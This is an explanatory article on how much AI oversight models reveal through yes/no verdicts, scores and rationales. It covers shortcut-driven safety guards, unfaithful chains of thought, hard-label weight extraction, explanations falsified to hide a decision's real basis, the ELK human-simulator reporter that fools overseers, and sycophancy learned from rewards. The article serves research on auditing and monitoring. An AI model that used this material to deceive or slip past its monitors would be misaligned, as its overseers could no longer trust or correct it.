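# What a yes/no verdict hides: output bandwidth and the internal reasons of oversight models

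## What does a yes/no verdict leave open?

An AI overseer is a model that checks the inputs or outputs of other models. Developers use overseers to screen what people type into chatbots, to stop a software agent before it runs a destructive command, and to grade answers during training. Overseers have different names for different jobs. A monitor reads the record of an agent's actions and flags anything harmful. A safety guard classifies prompts and responses under a content policy, a judge grades or compares answers, and a reward model supplies the scores that developers use to train another model. This checking can take a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced two freely downloadable guards, reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some of the company's launches.

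Most overseers return very little. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes guard models as classifiers that read a policy and answer safe or unsafe. The monitors in the paper's own benchmark give a suspicion score from 1 to 10, and the deployer chooses the score that triggers an alarm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a deployed classifier that stands in for the person who would otherwise approve each risky command from Claude Code, a programming agent. Its first stage emits a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow, and if the action is allowed, that token is the only output. A second stage runs only after a "yes". It reviews the same material and writes a chain of thought, which is text that a model produces before its final answer and can use in reaching it.

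An overseer's verdict is the label it returns. A verdict without a probability or score is called a hard label. A rationale is the written reasons for the verdict, and the mechanism is the computation inside the model that turns the input into the verdict. Many mechanisms can produce the same verdict, so the verdict leaves the mechanism underdetermined, meaning that more than one explanation fits the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits both one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples.

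The opposite of underdetermined is identifiable. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call an explanation identifiable when it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity. An overseer's rule or mechanism is identifiable from a given kind of evidence if that evidence determines it uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as swapping the names of two internal states.

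### From the checked cases to the rule

A hypothetical monitor labels messages safe or unsafe based only on three yes/no features: whether the message asks for harmful instructions (A), whether it contains profanity (B) and whether it is long (C). There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of message. A verdict rule gives each kind one of two labels, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. An auditor tests one message from each of five kinds. If the monitor always gives messages of the same kind the same label, each test halves the number of rules that fit the verdicts so far, leaving 8 after five tests. The last columns below show two of these rules.

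| Asks for harm (A) | Profanity (B) | Long (C) | Observed verdict | Rule "A" | Rule "A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | safe | safe | safe |
| no | no | yes | safe | safe | safe |
| no | yes | yes | safe | safe | safe |
| yes | yes | no | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| yes | yes | yes | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| yes | no | no | not checked | unsafe | safe |
| yes | no | yes | not checked | unsafe | safe |
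| no | yes | no | not checked | safe | safe |

The auditor hopes the monitor flags every request for harmful instructions. A monitor that flags these requests only when they are impolite has passed every check so far, but it will let through every polite one.

In machine learning this is the problem of shortcuts, which *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) defines as easy but non-causal rules that fail when the data change. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) applies the idea to safety training, where words such as "exploit" often accompany a refusal in the training data but do not determine whether a request is harmful. Models tend to learn such simple cues before they learn to recognize intent. A guard that relies on them may flag "How can I not bomb the test at school?", a harmless example from *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*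 (2026). In the tests in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard Granite raised false alarms on 1.77% of harmless prompts with one suspicious trigger word and on 10.62% of those with three. The counts are small (two false alarms in the one-word group), and two other guards raised none. But on a prompt that is both harmful and full of trigger words, all of these guards could return the same correct "unsafe".

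Training data can have the same gap as the auditor's five checks. As OpenAI points out, a conventional safety classifier isn't given the policy it enforces and has to infer it from labelled examples. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) audited a widely used training set in which no refusal of a harmful prompt is labelled "harmful", so "flag harmful content" and "flag harmful content unless a refusal comes with it" give the same answers on all of those examples. One remedy is to add the missing examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) paired harmful examples with benign ones that use the same sensitive vocabulary, so that the vocabulary alone no longer predicts the label. For the three-feature monitor, that means adding polite requests for harm and harmless messages with swearing.

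Good results on ordinary test data are weak evidence that the hole is gone, because test data usually come from the same source as the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes models for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health records that scored equally well on ordinary tests but performed differently on stress tests, sometimes only because their training began with different random numbers.

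So a correct verdict is less useful to an overseer's user if a shortcut produced it, because the shortcut may not work on the next case. The reason for a wrong verdict also matters, because it affects how to fix the overseer. In most of the missed dangerous actions that Anthropic examined, the Claude Code classifier had detected the danger but wrongly accepted "approval-shaped evidence" as consent. For instance, it treated the request "Clean up the PR" as consent to a command that overwrites shared code history, though the request doesn't mention overwriting anything. A classifier that had missed the danger altogether would also have returned "allow", but it would need a different fix.

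### From the rule to the mechanism

Suppose the auditor now checks the remaining three kinds of message and finds that the rule is "A". Further verdicts can add no information, but the monitor could still be computing the rule in more than one way. It might check only for a request for harmful instructions, or it might compute "(A and B) or (A and not B)", which sorts messages by profanity and then checks each group for a harmful request. Monitors that work in these two ways are behaviourally identical, meaning that they give the same output on every input in a stated set, here all eight kinds.

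The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes transient underdetermination, which holds only for the evidence gathered so far, from permanent underdetermination, which holds for all possible evidence. The auditor's uncertainty about the rule was transient, and three more checks resolved it. If verdicts are the only evidence, uncertainty about the mechanism is permanent. Looking inside the model provides another kind of evidence, but Méloux and colleagues found that in very small networks, many incompatible explanations remained even with this evidence.

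That is hardly a loss for a user whose messages really do come in only eight kinds. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model, whether or not it is the only one. It becomes a problem when the model or its inputs change. If further training damages the branch for clean language, the two-branch monitor turns into "A and B" and starts missing polite requests, while the simpler monitor has no such branch to damage. Real messages also don't always fit the table's categories. The two-branch monitor might treat a half-censored swear word as neither profane nor clean, and could then miss a harmful request that contains one.

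### From the mechanism to the stated reasons

The monitor could also add the sentence "This message asks for harmful instructions" to each alarm. For a profane message that does ask for them, the sentence is true even if the monitor follows "A and B". A monitor that follows this rule could print the sentence with every alarm and never reveal that profanity played a part. A rationale is faithful only if it reports what actually produced the verdict, so a true statement about the message can still be unfaithful. The sentence is another output of the model, and the computation behind it may have little in common with the computation behind the label.

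OpenAI acknowledges the problem in its own guards. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take a written policy and a piece of content, and return a classification and a chain of thought that developers can read. OpenAI trained their in-house forerunner with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the correct judgments of human experts. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the technical report on the released models, says that OpenAI put no direct optimisation pressure on the chain of thought. It also warns that the chain of thought can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy the guard was supposed to apply. A developer may therefore get a correct label under the right policy, but with reasoning that draws on a different one.

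### Four ways to return more than a label

If a yes/no verdict reveals too little, a designer can ask the model for a graded score, several answer fields, an explanation in a fixed format, or reasons in free text. How much each output can narrow down the rule behind the verdict depends partly on how many bits it carries, but the four outputs are also evidence of different things.

A graded score shows how far a case lies from the threshold. Imagine that a monitor adds 0.6 for a harmful request and 0.3 for profanity, and calls a message unsafe above 0.5. Its verdicts follow rule "A" exactly. But its scores, 0.6 for a polite harmful request and 0.9 for a profane one, show that profanity also counts, and if a user raised the threshold to 0.7, the verdicts would follow "A and B". In practice, a model may use only some of the values on a fine scale. The monitor prompt in *Spilling the Beans* (2025)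 asks for a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and tells the model not to keep to multiples of 5 or 10. Judges do tend to keep to such multiples. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that on a 99-point scale GPT-4o, now an old model, gave multiples of five an average probability of 0.036 each, and the numbers next to them only 0.002 each.

A model can split its verdict into several answer fields. The guard built in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) returns three labels: whether the request is harmful, whether the response complies, and whether the response is harmful. Fields like these show what a model can detect, but not that it used one answer to reach another. In Na's guard, three separate output layers take the same internal summary of the text as input, and none receives the others' answers. Similarly, adding a profanity field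 to the example monitor would not show whether profanity affects the safety verdict.

An explanation of fixed form answers one set question, such as which smallest change to the input would reverse the verdict. Take a profane message that asks for harmful instructions. Under "A", only removing the request makes it safe. Under "A and B", removing the profanity also works, so if the monitor returns "without the profanity this would be safe", the auditor can rule out "A". The auditor can also test that answer by submitting the message without the profanity. This format describes only the rule, not how the monitor computes it. If one monitor computes "A" directly and another computes it in two branches, the smallest change that reverses the verdict is the same for both on every message.

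Free-text reasons can include any consideration, even one that no designer thought to give a field. They are also useful in operation because, when the Claude Code classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route. They are the hardest of the four for an auditor to check, because the format has no built-in test.

### Revealing more and learning to produce more

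The same richer output can come from reading more out of a finished model or from training a model to produce more. Reading a finished judge's probabilities is a clear example of the first. If a judge puts 0.5 on the first of three grades, 0.2 on the second and 0.3 on the third, the usual practice is to report only the first grade. The full distribution also shows a second peak at the third grade, and reading it doesn't change the judge.

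Asking a model for written reasons can change its verdict if it writes them first. A post-hoc rationale is written too late to affect the verdict, but a chain of thought becomes part of the computation that produces it, even though the model's weights stay the same. The two stages of the Claude Code classifier share a prompt except for its final instruction, which asks the first stage to lean towards blocking and the second to reason carefully. According to Anthropic, adding the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions but raised misses from 6.6% to 17% on only 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Some of that shift may come from the change of instruction rather than from the reasoning. The written reasons are part of the second decision, so they don't show why the first stage answered "yes".

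Training for more output goes further because it changes the weights and possibly the mechanism. Outcome supervision rewards only the correct verdict, while rationale supervision also rewards the quality of the stated reasons. Even just adding reasons to the training examples can change the verdicts. Na trained copies of the same base models on the same 127,465 examples, once to give only labels and once to write reasoning first. With a Llama model of about a billion parameters, the two versions scored almost the same on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, at 81.42 and 81.35. With the smaller T5 model, the label-only version scored 80.02 and the reasoning version 72.97. An auditor who studies the reasoning version is studying a different model from the label-only one, and their mechanisms may differ even when their scores are similar. Na suggests pairing a label-only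 guard with a post-hoc rationale when someone requests an audit trail. However, Na's own label-only guard cannot write text, so another model would have to supply the reasons, and it would have no access to the guard's computation unless someone built that in.

Some evidence suggests that training a network for more outputs can also make its mechanism easier to identify. Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks to compute between one and six logical functions of the same two inputs at once. The number of valid explanations for a network's behaviour fell as the number of functions rose to four, and did not change significantly after that. The extra outputs were further answers about the inputs, each with a correct value to train on, rather than statements of reasons.

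## How many questions reveal what a yes/no overseer relies on?

A yes/no answer carries at most one bit of information. A series of k answers can take at most 2^k forms, so it can distinguish at most 2^k rules. To identify one of N rules, an auditor therefore needs at least log2 N answers in the worst case, even if each question is chosen based on earlier answers. For the 256 possible rules of the three-feature monitor, that means 8 answers, one for each kind of message.

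With n yes/no features there are 2^n kinds of message and 2^(2^n) possible rules, so an auditor needs 2^n answers to identify the monitor's rule. For twenty features, that is 1,048,576 answers. The auditor can do much better only by knowing something about the rule in advance. Suppose the monitor flags a message exactly when it has every feature on some unknown list. There are 2^20 possible lists, so the auditor needs at least 20 answers, and 20 are enough. For each feature, the auditor submits a message that has the other nineteen. If the monitor flags it, the missing feature isn't on the list; otherwise, it is.

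Sometimes the auditor needs far more questions than the minimum. Suppose the monitor flags exactly one of the 1,048,576 kinds of message. There are again 2^20 candidate rules, but each "safe" answer eliminates only one of them, so in the worst case the auditor needs 1,048,575 answers. An overseer that behaves well except on one rare kind of input is hard to catch for the same reason.

Longer answers lower the minimum number of questions. A score from 1 to 10 can carry up to log2 10, or about 3.3 bits, so three scores could in principle distinguish 256 rules. In practice, the benefit of a longer answer depends on what it contains.

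### Auditing one property

An auditor rarely needs the whole rule and often needs to know only whether one feature, such as profanity, can change the verdict. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies how many questions this takes. In its framework, a data scientist holds a secret model, and the auditor knows only its general type, such as a linear classifier. The auditor submits inputs one at a time. For each input, the data scientist returns a label and an explanation, in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand. The auditor decides when to stop and then answers whether the model has the property in question.

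A score between 0 and 1 measures the degree to which a model has a property. The property is testable if any two models of the given type that return the same label on every input also have the same score. For example, "Profanity can change the verdict" is testable. If a property isn't testable, no number of labels can determine its score. "The monitor sorts messages by profanity first" isn't testable, because a monitor that does so can return the same labels as one that ignores profanity.

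Yadav and colleagues examine feature sensitivity, which is the share of responsive pairs among pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature of interest. A pair is responsive if the model gives its two members different labels. If the three-feature monitor follows the rule "harmful request and profanity", two of the four pairs that differ only in profanity are responsive, so its sensitivity to profanity is 0.5.

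In the simplest audit, the auditor uses no explanations and submits random pairs until one is responsive. If a share ε of all pairs is responsive, the chance that n random pairs all miss is (1 − ε)^n, and the auditor needs about (1/ε) × ln(1/δ) pairs to push that chance below δ. When one pair in a hundred is responsive, about 460 pairs reduce the risk of missing the dependence to 1%. When only one pair in a million is responsive, the same confidence takes about 4.6 million pairs. The method works on any model, but it needs the most pairs when the feature rarely affects the verdict.

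### Why one counterfactual can be enough

A counterfactual explanation gives the closest input that would have received a different label. Yadav and colleagues prove that a single counterfactual is enough to determine whether a feature matters to a linear classifier. A linear classifier labels an input by the sign of w·x + b, where x is the list of feature values, w is the list of their weights, and b is a constant. A feature can change the label only if its weight is not zero.

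For example, a monitor might score messages for severity, length and profanity. Its weights are 3, 0 and 4, its constant is −5, and it flags a message when the total is positive. The auditor, who doesn't know the weights or the constant, submits a message with the values (1, 7, 2). The total is 3 + 0 + 8 − 5 = 6, so the monitor flags it.

1. The boundary between the two labels is the flat surface on which w·x + b = 0.
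2. The shortest route from a point to a flat surface is perpendicular to the surface, and w points in exactly that direction. The route is therefore a multiple of w. The multiple is (w·x + b)/‖w‖², here 6/25 = 0.24, so the route meets the boundary at (0.28, 7, 1.04).
3. The counterfactual x′ lies a tiny step beyond that point in the same direction. The difference x − x′ is therefore parallel to w. Here it is about (0.72, 0, 0.96).
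4. The auditor reads off the entry for the feature of interest. The entry for length is zero, so length has no weight and can't affect any verdict. Severity and profanity both can.

The auditor learns the direction of w but not its size, and doesn't need to work out b. Without explanations, known methods learn the whole classifier to within error ε using on the order of d log(1/ε) label queries, where d is the number of features.

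The comparison slightly overstates the counterfactual's advantage because it counts queries rather than bits, and a counterfactual is a list of d numbers while a label is one bit. The result also depends on what "closest" means. *XAudit* uses straight-line distance. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) finds that the number of queries needed to recover a linear model changes with the distance function and with how robust the counterfactuals have to be. If the example monitor minimised the sum of the changes to all features, it would change only profanity, which has the largest weight, and return a point just beyond (1, 7, 0.5). The change in severity would then be zero even though severity matters. An overseer that reports the fewest words to delete from a message may leave out real causes in the same way.

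### True explanations that help less

An anchor explanation gives a region around the input in which all, or nearly all, points have the same label. It can be true and still add nothing to what the auditor learns from the label. Suppose a monitor flags as unsafe every message whose risk value exceeds a threshold the auditor doesn't know, and it flags a message with the value 7. The anchor "everything from 7 to 9 is unsafe" is correct, but the auditor could already infer it from the label. The anchor "everything from 4 to 9 is unsafe" would narrow down the threshold.

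Yadav and colleagues show that the same thing can happen with any number of features. They take linear classifiers with b = 0 and an anchor that contains only the positive multiples of x. Multiplying x by a positive number doesn't change the sign of w·x for any w, so every classifier that fits the label also fits the anchor, and the auditor again needs on the order of d log(1/ε) queries. Typical anchors did better in their experiments. On the Adult income dataset, the auditor reached a lower error with anchors than without them, using fewer than half as many queries. Still, an agreement to provide anchors guarantees the auditor little, since the data scientist could keep to it by providing useless ones.

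A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of simple tests, so the natural explanation of a decision is the list of tests the input went through. The auditor checks whether the feature of interest is on the list. If not, the auditor changes one of the tested values to send the next query down another branch. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to the size of the tree, but the average was far lower. The table compares this method with random testing. The feature of interest was gender, except in the Covertype forest data, where it was the type of wilderness area.

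| Dataset and tree depth | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with explanations | Average queries by random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Adult, 15 | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Covertype, 9 | 383 | 2 | 13 |
| Covertype, 15 | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit Default, 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit Default, 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

In the depth-9 Adult tree, only 3 of the 188 nodes tested gender, and the auditor still found one in about 11 queries. These averages measure how fast an auditor finds a dependence that exists. Confirming that a feature is absent takes longer because the auditor has to check every path.

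The two columns also measure slightly different things. Random testing looks for an input whose label changes with gender. The path-based auditor stops as soon as gender appears in a path, which *XAudit* treats as proof of sensitivity. In a tree built like the earlier two-branch monitor, profanity would appear in every path without ever changing a verdict, and the auditor would wrongly report that the verdict is sensitive to it. But the path would also reveal the order of the tree's tests, which is part of the mechanism that labels can't show.

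### Gradients against ordinary outputs

A gradient shows, for each input number, how much the model's output would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. For an image classifier, developers often display it as a heat map of the pixels that mattered most. For the linear function f(x) = w·x, the gradient is w, so one gradient reveals the entire model.

In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) compared gradient queries, which also return the model's output, with ordinary queries on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. Recovering a one-layer network took one gradient query, compared with 784 ordinary ones. A copy of a small convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary ones.

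The ordinary queries in this comparison return f(x), the model's numerical output, rather than a yes or no, although the paper sometimes uses the word "labels". Each output can be turned into one equation in the one-layer network's 784 unknown weights, so 784 queries are enough to recover them. The same number of yes/no answers would supply at most 784 bits, or one bit per weight, and less if the answers aren't evenly split. The experiment therefore compares a rich answer with a fairly rich one and doesn't directly test hard labels.

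Recovering a network takes fewer gradient queries than ordinary queries, largely because each gradient contains more numbers. A network with d inputs and one hidden layer of h units has dh + h weights. A gradient query returns d numbers, while an ordinary query returns one. Milli and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the weights, on the order of h log h gradient queries are enough, whereas the number of ordinary queries must grow at least in proportion to dh, so using gradients reduces the number of queries by roughly a factor of d.

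In practice the saving shrank as models became more complex. It was about a thousandfold for the one-layer network, a hundredfold for the small convolutional network, and tenfold for the larger image models VGG11 and ResNet-18. When the researchers tried to copy VGG11 with a ResNet-18 network, gradients helped very little. In all of these experiments, the researchers judged the copies by their accuracy on test images. For the one-layer network, the queries also determine the weights exactly. But a copy of a more complex network can match the original's accuracy and still rely on different features, so the figures for those networks are better evidence of how many queries it takes to imitate a model than of how many it takes to audit one.

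### Recovering weights from labels alone

Hard labels alone can reveal the weights of a ReLU network, in which each hidden neuron passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first method for doing this, but the work it requires grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) then reported a method whose queries and computing time grow only polynomially. It recovers the weights up to changes that leave every label the same, such as reordering the neurons in a layer. The information comes from the exact shape of the boundary between labels, which depends on all of the network's layers.

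Their main example was an image classifier with 935,370 parameters. At 64 bits per parameter, its weights contain about 60 million bits. A label with ten possible values carries at most 3.3 bits, so recovering the weights at full precision would take at least 18 million labels. A polynomial number of queries can be that large or much larger, so the result is consistent with the counting bound. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, attacked a network with only 64 neurons in each of its four hidden layers. To recover the weights up to scale and sign, they needed about 21 million queries for the first layer and 1.8 billion for the second. For the third layer, they used 4.9 billion queries and recovered 26 of the 64 neurons.

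The result rests on four assumptions:

- The attacker knows the architecture, including the number of layers and of neurons in each.
- The attacker can submit any list of real numbers as an input, including ones that correspond to no real image.
- The network calculates with high numerical precision.
- The network consists entirely of fully connected layers with ReLU neurons. Chen, Tang and colleagues have since extended the approach to the convolutional part of a small image network.

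Even under these assumptions, researchers disagree about whether the attack is really polynomial. The claim holds only if the attacker can observe every neuron switching between zero and positive output after a reasonable number of queries. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, trained 20-layer networks on images of digits and clothing and found neurons that almost never switched. The lowest switching probabilities fell exponentially with depth, so the number of queries needed to see a switch rose exponentially. The attacker can't leave out a neuron that is almost always on, because the missing weights cause errors in later layers. Carlini and colleagues had mentioned such neurons but considered them rare, and they acknowledged that someone could build a network to resist their method.

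Ito and colleagues get around the problem by recovering a network that gives the same outputs as long as the rarely switching neurons stay in their usual state. That network is nearly as good as the original for someone who wants to copy the model, but an auditor has more reason to worry, because an overseer's response to a very unusual input could depend on one of those neurons.

The demonstrations have also been less complete than the headline result. For their large example, Carlini and colleagues calculated some quantities from the network's internals, assumed that they had recovered all earlier layers perfectly, and skipped a matching step that would have taken weeks. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reports the first attack to recover trained deep ReLU networks using labels alone from start to finish. These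 networks had 4 or 6 hidden layers of only 16 neurons each. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 inputs, which were random noise rather than real images.

These results are consistent with the earlier conclusion that verdicts leave the mechanism permanently underdetermined, because the inputs and the auditor's prior knowledge differ. The three-feature monitor has only eight possible inputs, and its auditor doesn't know how it is built. A ReLU network that accepts any real numbers has infinitely many inputs, and a known architecture rules out most other ways of computing the same labels. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves that for most such networks the complete numerical function determines the weights, apart from reordering and rescaling neurons. Labels determine less, because they stay the same if the network adds the same amount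 to every class's score or multiplies all the scores by the same positive number. Méloux and colleagues showed with tiny networks that even exact weights are not yet an explanation.

A language model that screens text is a much harder target. Its text interface accepts only tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so an auditor can't change an input by an arbitrarily small amount. Language models also use components, such as attention, that the theory of fully connected ReLU networks doesn't cover. They often run at low numerical precision, and the owner may keep the architecture secret.

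Even with unlimited time, an auditor who can only submit text may be unable to determine the overseer's weights exactly from its verdicts. If messages have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them. Unless one lies exactly on the threshold between two labels, a small enough change to all of the weights would leave every verdict the same. The complete list of verdicts would still settle any testable property, such as whether profanity ever matters, but it is far too long for anyone to go through.

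### When the explanations may be false

The reduction in queries in *XAudit* depends on honest answers. If the data scientist returns labels and explanations from a different model, the auditor can't detect it. Yadav and colleagues suggest having a trusted third party hold the model and answer the queries.

Yadav and colleagues also consider a data scientist who returns correct labels, perhaps because the auditor could catch false ones with examples of their own, but invents the explanations. An auditor can check an anchor by sampling points from its region and measuring the share with the promised label. Estimating that share to within Δ takes a number of samples proportional to 1/Δ², while random testing without explanations takes a number of pairs proportional to 1/ε. With both Δ and ε at 0.01 and a 1% risk of error, the standard formula gives about 26,500 samples to check a single anchor,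 compared with about 460 pairs for the whole audit without anchors. Yadav and colleagues conclude that if the data scientist is likely to lie, the auditor does better to ignore anchors.

A counterfactual is correct only if the new input has a different label and no closer input does. An auditor can check the new input's label with one query. Checking that no closer input has a different label may require a search of the whole region around the original input, which is computationally hard for some types of model. A dishonest data scientist could therefore return a counterfactual that isn't the closest. Suppose length does have a small weight in the example monitor. The data scientist could return a message that the monitor labels safe and that differs from the original only in severity and profanity. The auditor would confirm the label and wrongly conclude that length plays no part.

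Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, prove a more general limit. They compare a remote service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. In their model, an input has features that the service may use and others that it wants to hide. A legitimate classifier ignores the hidden features. A dishonest service decides using all the features, then finds a legitimate classifier that would have made the same decision about that input and explains that classifier instead.

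A legitimate classifier that agrees with the actual decision always exists and is easy to find. For every legitimate classifier, another gives the opposite answer on every input, and exactly one of the two agrees with the decision. So half of all legitimate classifiers can be used to hide the real reason for it. The user sees a true statement about the input and a decision that fits it, so they can never detect the lie from a single explanation.

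Several queries can reveal that a service relies on hidden features. If two people have the same permitted features but receive different decisions, the service must be using something it doesn't admit to. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such people an incoherent pair and prove that one exists whenever the decisions depend on the hidden features. This is the same as Yadav and colleagues' responsive pair, except that the two people can differ in a group of hidden features instead of one. An auditor who can't trust the explanations must therefore compare decisions, and in the worst case may have to test every possible input to be certain.

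Typical cases are easier but still take many queries. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit dataset of 1,000 bank clients and treated employment, sex and marital status, age, and foreign status as the hidden features. When they replaced all four of a client's hidden features with another client's, the prediction changed in 4.25% of cases on average. When they replaced only sex and marital status, it changed in 0.27%. They calculate that a user would have to test 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of finding an incoherent pair if one exists. (Applying the random-testing formula to the average rates gives somewhat lower figures of about 110 and 1,700.) A service can also limit the number of queries or block users who send suspiciously similar ones.

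Le Merrer and Trédan had deliberate deception in mind, but their proof applies, whatever the motive, whenever the explanation describes a process other than the one that made the decision. This can also happen when a model writes free-text reasons for its own verdict.

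## Can two overseers agree on every checked case for different reasons?

Comparing two overseers' verdicts is informative only on inputs where the verdicts differ. When the suspected shortcut is a feature of the text, software can often produce such inputs. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a system that looks for surface patterns correlated with a label in a dataset, removes each pattern from the inputs, and checks whether a classifier's predictions change. These tests showed that BERT, an early language model, relied on patterns that the related model RoBERTa ignored, a difference that the dataset's correlations could not reveal.

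Two overseers may agree on every case that anyone can check, even though only one of them works as its developers intended. This can happen when nobody can produce the inputs on which they would disagree, or when people can produce those inputs but can't tell which verdict is correct.

### Two reporters with the same training record

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes camera footage and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The AI chooses plans whose predicted footage people would approve of. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera while the footage still looks fine. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor would probably have to represent the tampering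 somewhere in its internal state.

To get this information, the developers add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter is in effect an overseer that gives a yes/no verdict on each plan. The developers train it on plans simple enough for people to know the right answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both answer every training question correctly.

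The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every position in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether it is on the pedestal. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | Can people tell? | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
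|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | yes | yes | yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | yes | no | no |
| A robber takes it and clumsily covers the camera | yes | no | no |
| A robber takes it and fakes the footage perfectly | no | no | yes |

Only cases like the first three rows can appear in training with reliable labels. Both reporters answer them correctly, so they have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If people mislabel even one case, the human simulator has a lower loss because it copies the mistake.

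Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would produce the human simulator or a different reporter, and they reject any method for which they can describe one plausible failure. They therefore show that good answers on checkable cases can't rule out the simulator, but they don't estimate how often training would produce one.

Better training data can rule out particular simulators. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, secretly tamper with the camera and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one that an observer would overlook. A reporter that simulates the observer gives a wrong answer and loses reward. But a reporter that simulates a tireless person who checks all hundred weaknesses still gets full reward, even though it would miss an attack based on physics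 that no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary training may give the predictor knowledge with much less computation than any process that also makes people understand it. If so, people would still be unable to check for some attacks with a practical amount of computation.

### Why a longer answer doesn't separate them

The same argument applies to answers longer than yes or no. The human simulator works out everything a person would believe about the scene, so it can also describe the robber's route or explain why the alarm stayed silent. Longer answers reduce the number of questions an auditor needs only if the candidate rules would produce different answers. Here the two reporters can give the same long answer about every plan that people can check, and the auditor has no known correct answer to compare against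 for any other plan.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews proposed solutions to the problem, considers getting reporters to draw more heavily on the predictor's internal state by rewarding answers that are harder to predict or more sensitive to changes in that state. A human simulator can earn this reward by using the internal state as a random seed. If the footage doesn't show what is in the robber's bag, the seed can determine whether the reporter describes tools or clothes. The answers vary more and depend on the predictor's state, but they describe an arbitrary scene that fits the footage.

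Detail helps when people can check it by other means. If the reporter adds that the diamond is now in a van outside, someone can search the van for evidence that the footage could not provide.

Language models already show a mild form of the problem in sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. The reward often favoured agreeing with wrong answers. In one version of the training, each prompt also stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When told that its evaluator could not be swayed at all, this model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without such statements. That average covers nine training runs. In six of them the model learned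 to respond strongly to the description of the evaluator, and in the other three it stayed sycophantic.

This task was easier than the vault in two ways. When the evaluator was only mildly suggestible, rejecting a wrong answer earned more than accepting it, so the training included cases that separated honest answers from agreeable ones. Harris and colleagues also knew the correct sums, so they could measure whether the method had worked.

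### Behaviourally identical classifiers

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, has proposed discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers as a simpler problem that keeps the main difficulty. An auditor receives two classifiers that return the same label on every input in an ambiguous set, but only one does so for the intended reason. The full task also includes inputs on which they disagree, and the auditor has to work out which classifier is more accurate on those inputs without correct labels for them. Since outputs can't settle this, the auditor may examine the classifiers' internal states.

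In the hard version of the problem, the auditor has no task inputs from outside the ambiguous set. In the relaxed version, it has such inputs but not their labels. In both versions, the auditor may use general text, such as the underlying language model's training data.

The three-feature monitor can illustrate the difference. The rules "A" and "A and B" agree on the five kinds of message that the auditor checked. In the hard version, the auditor has no polite requests for harmful instructions. The relaxed version gives the auditor plenty of them, so the auditor can see the two monitors disagree but can't find out which verdict is right. Anyone could supply that label for a real message, but not for a vault plan that nobody understands.

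Marks calls the general approach cognition-based oversight. It means judging a model by whether the model reaches its outputs through the intended process, whereas ordinary oversight means judging the outputs themselves.

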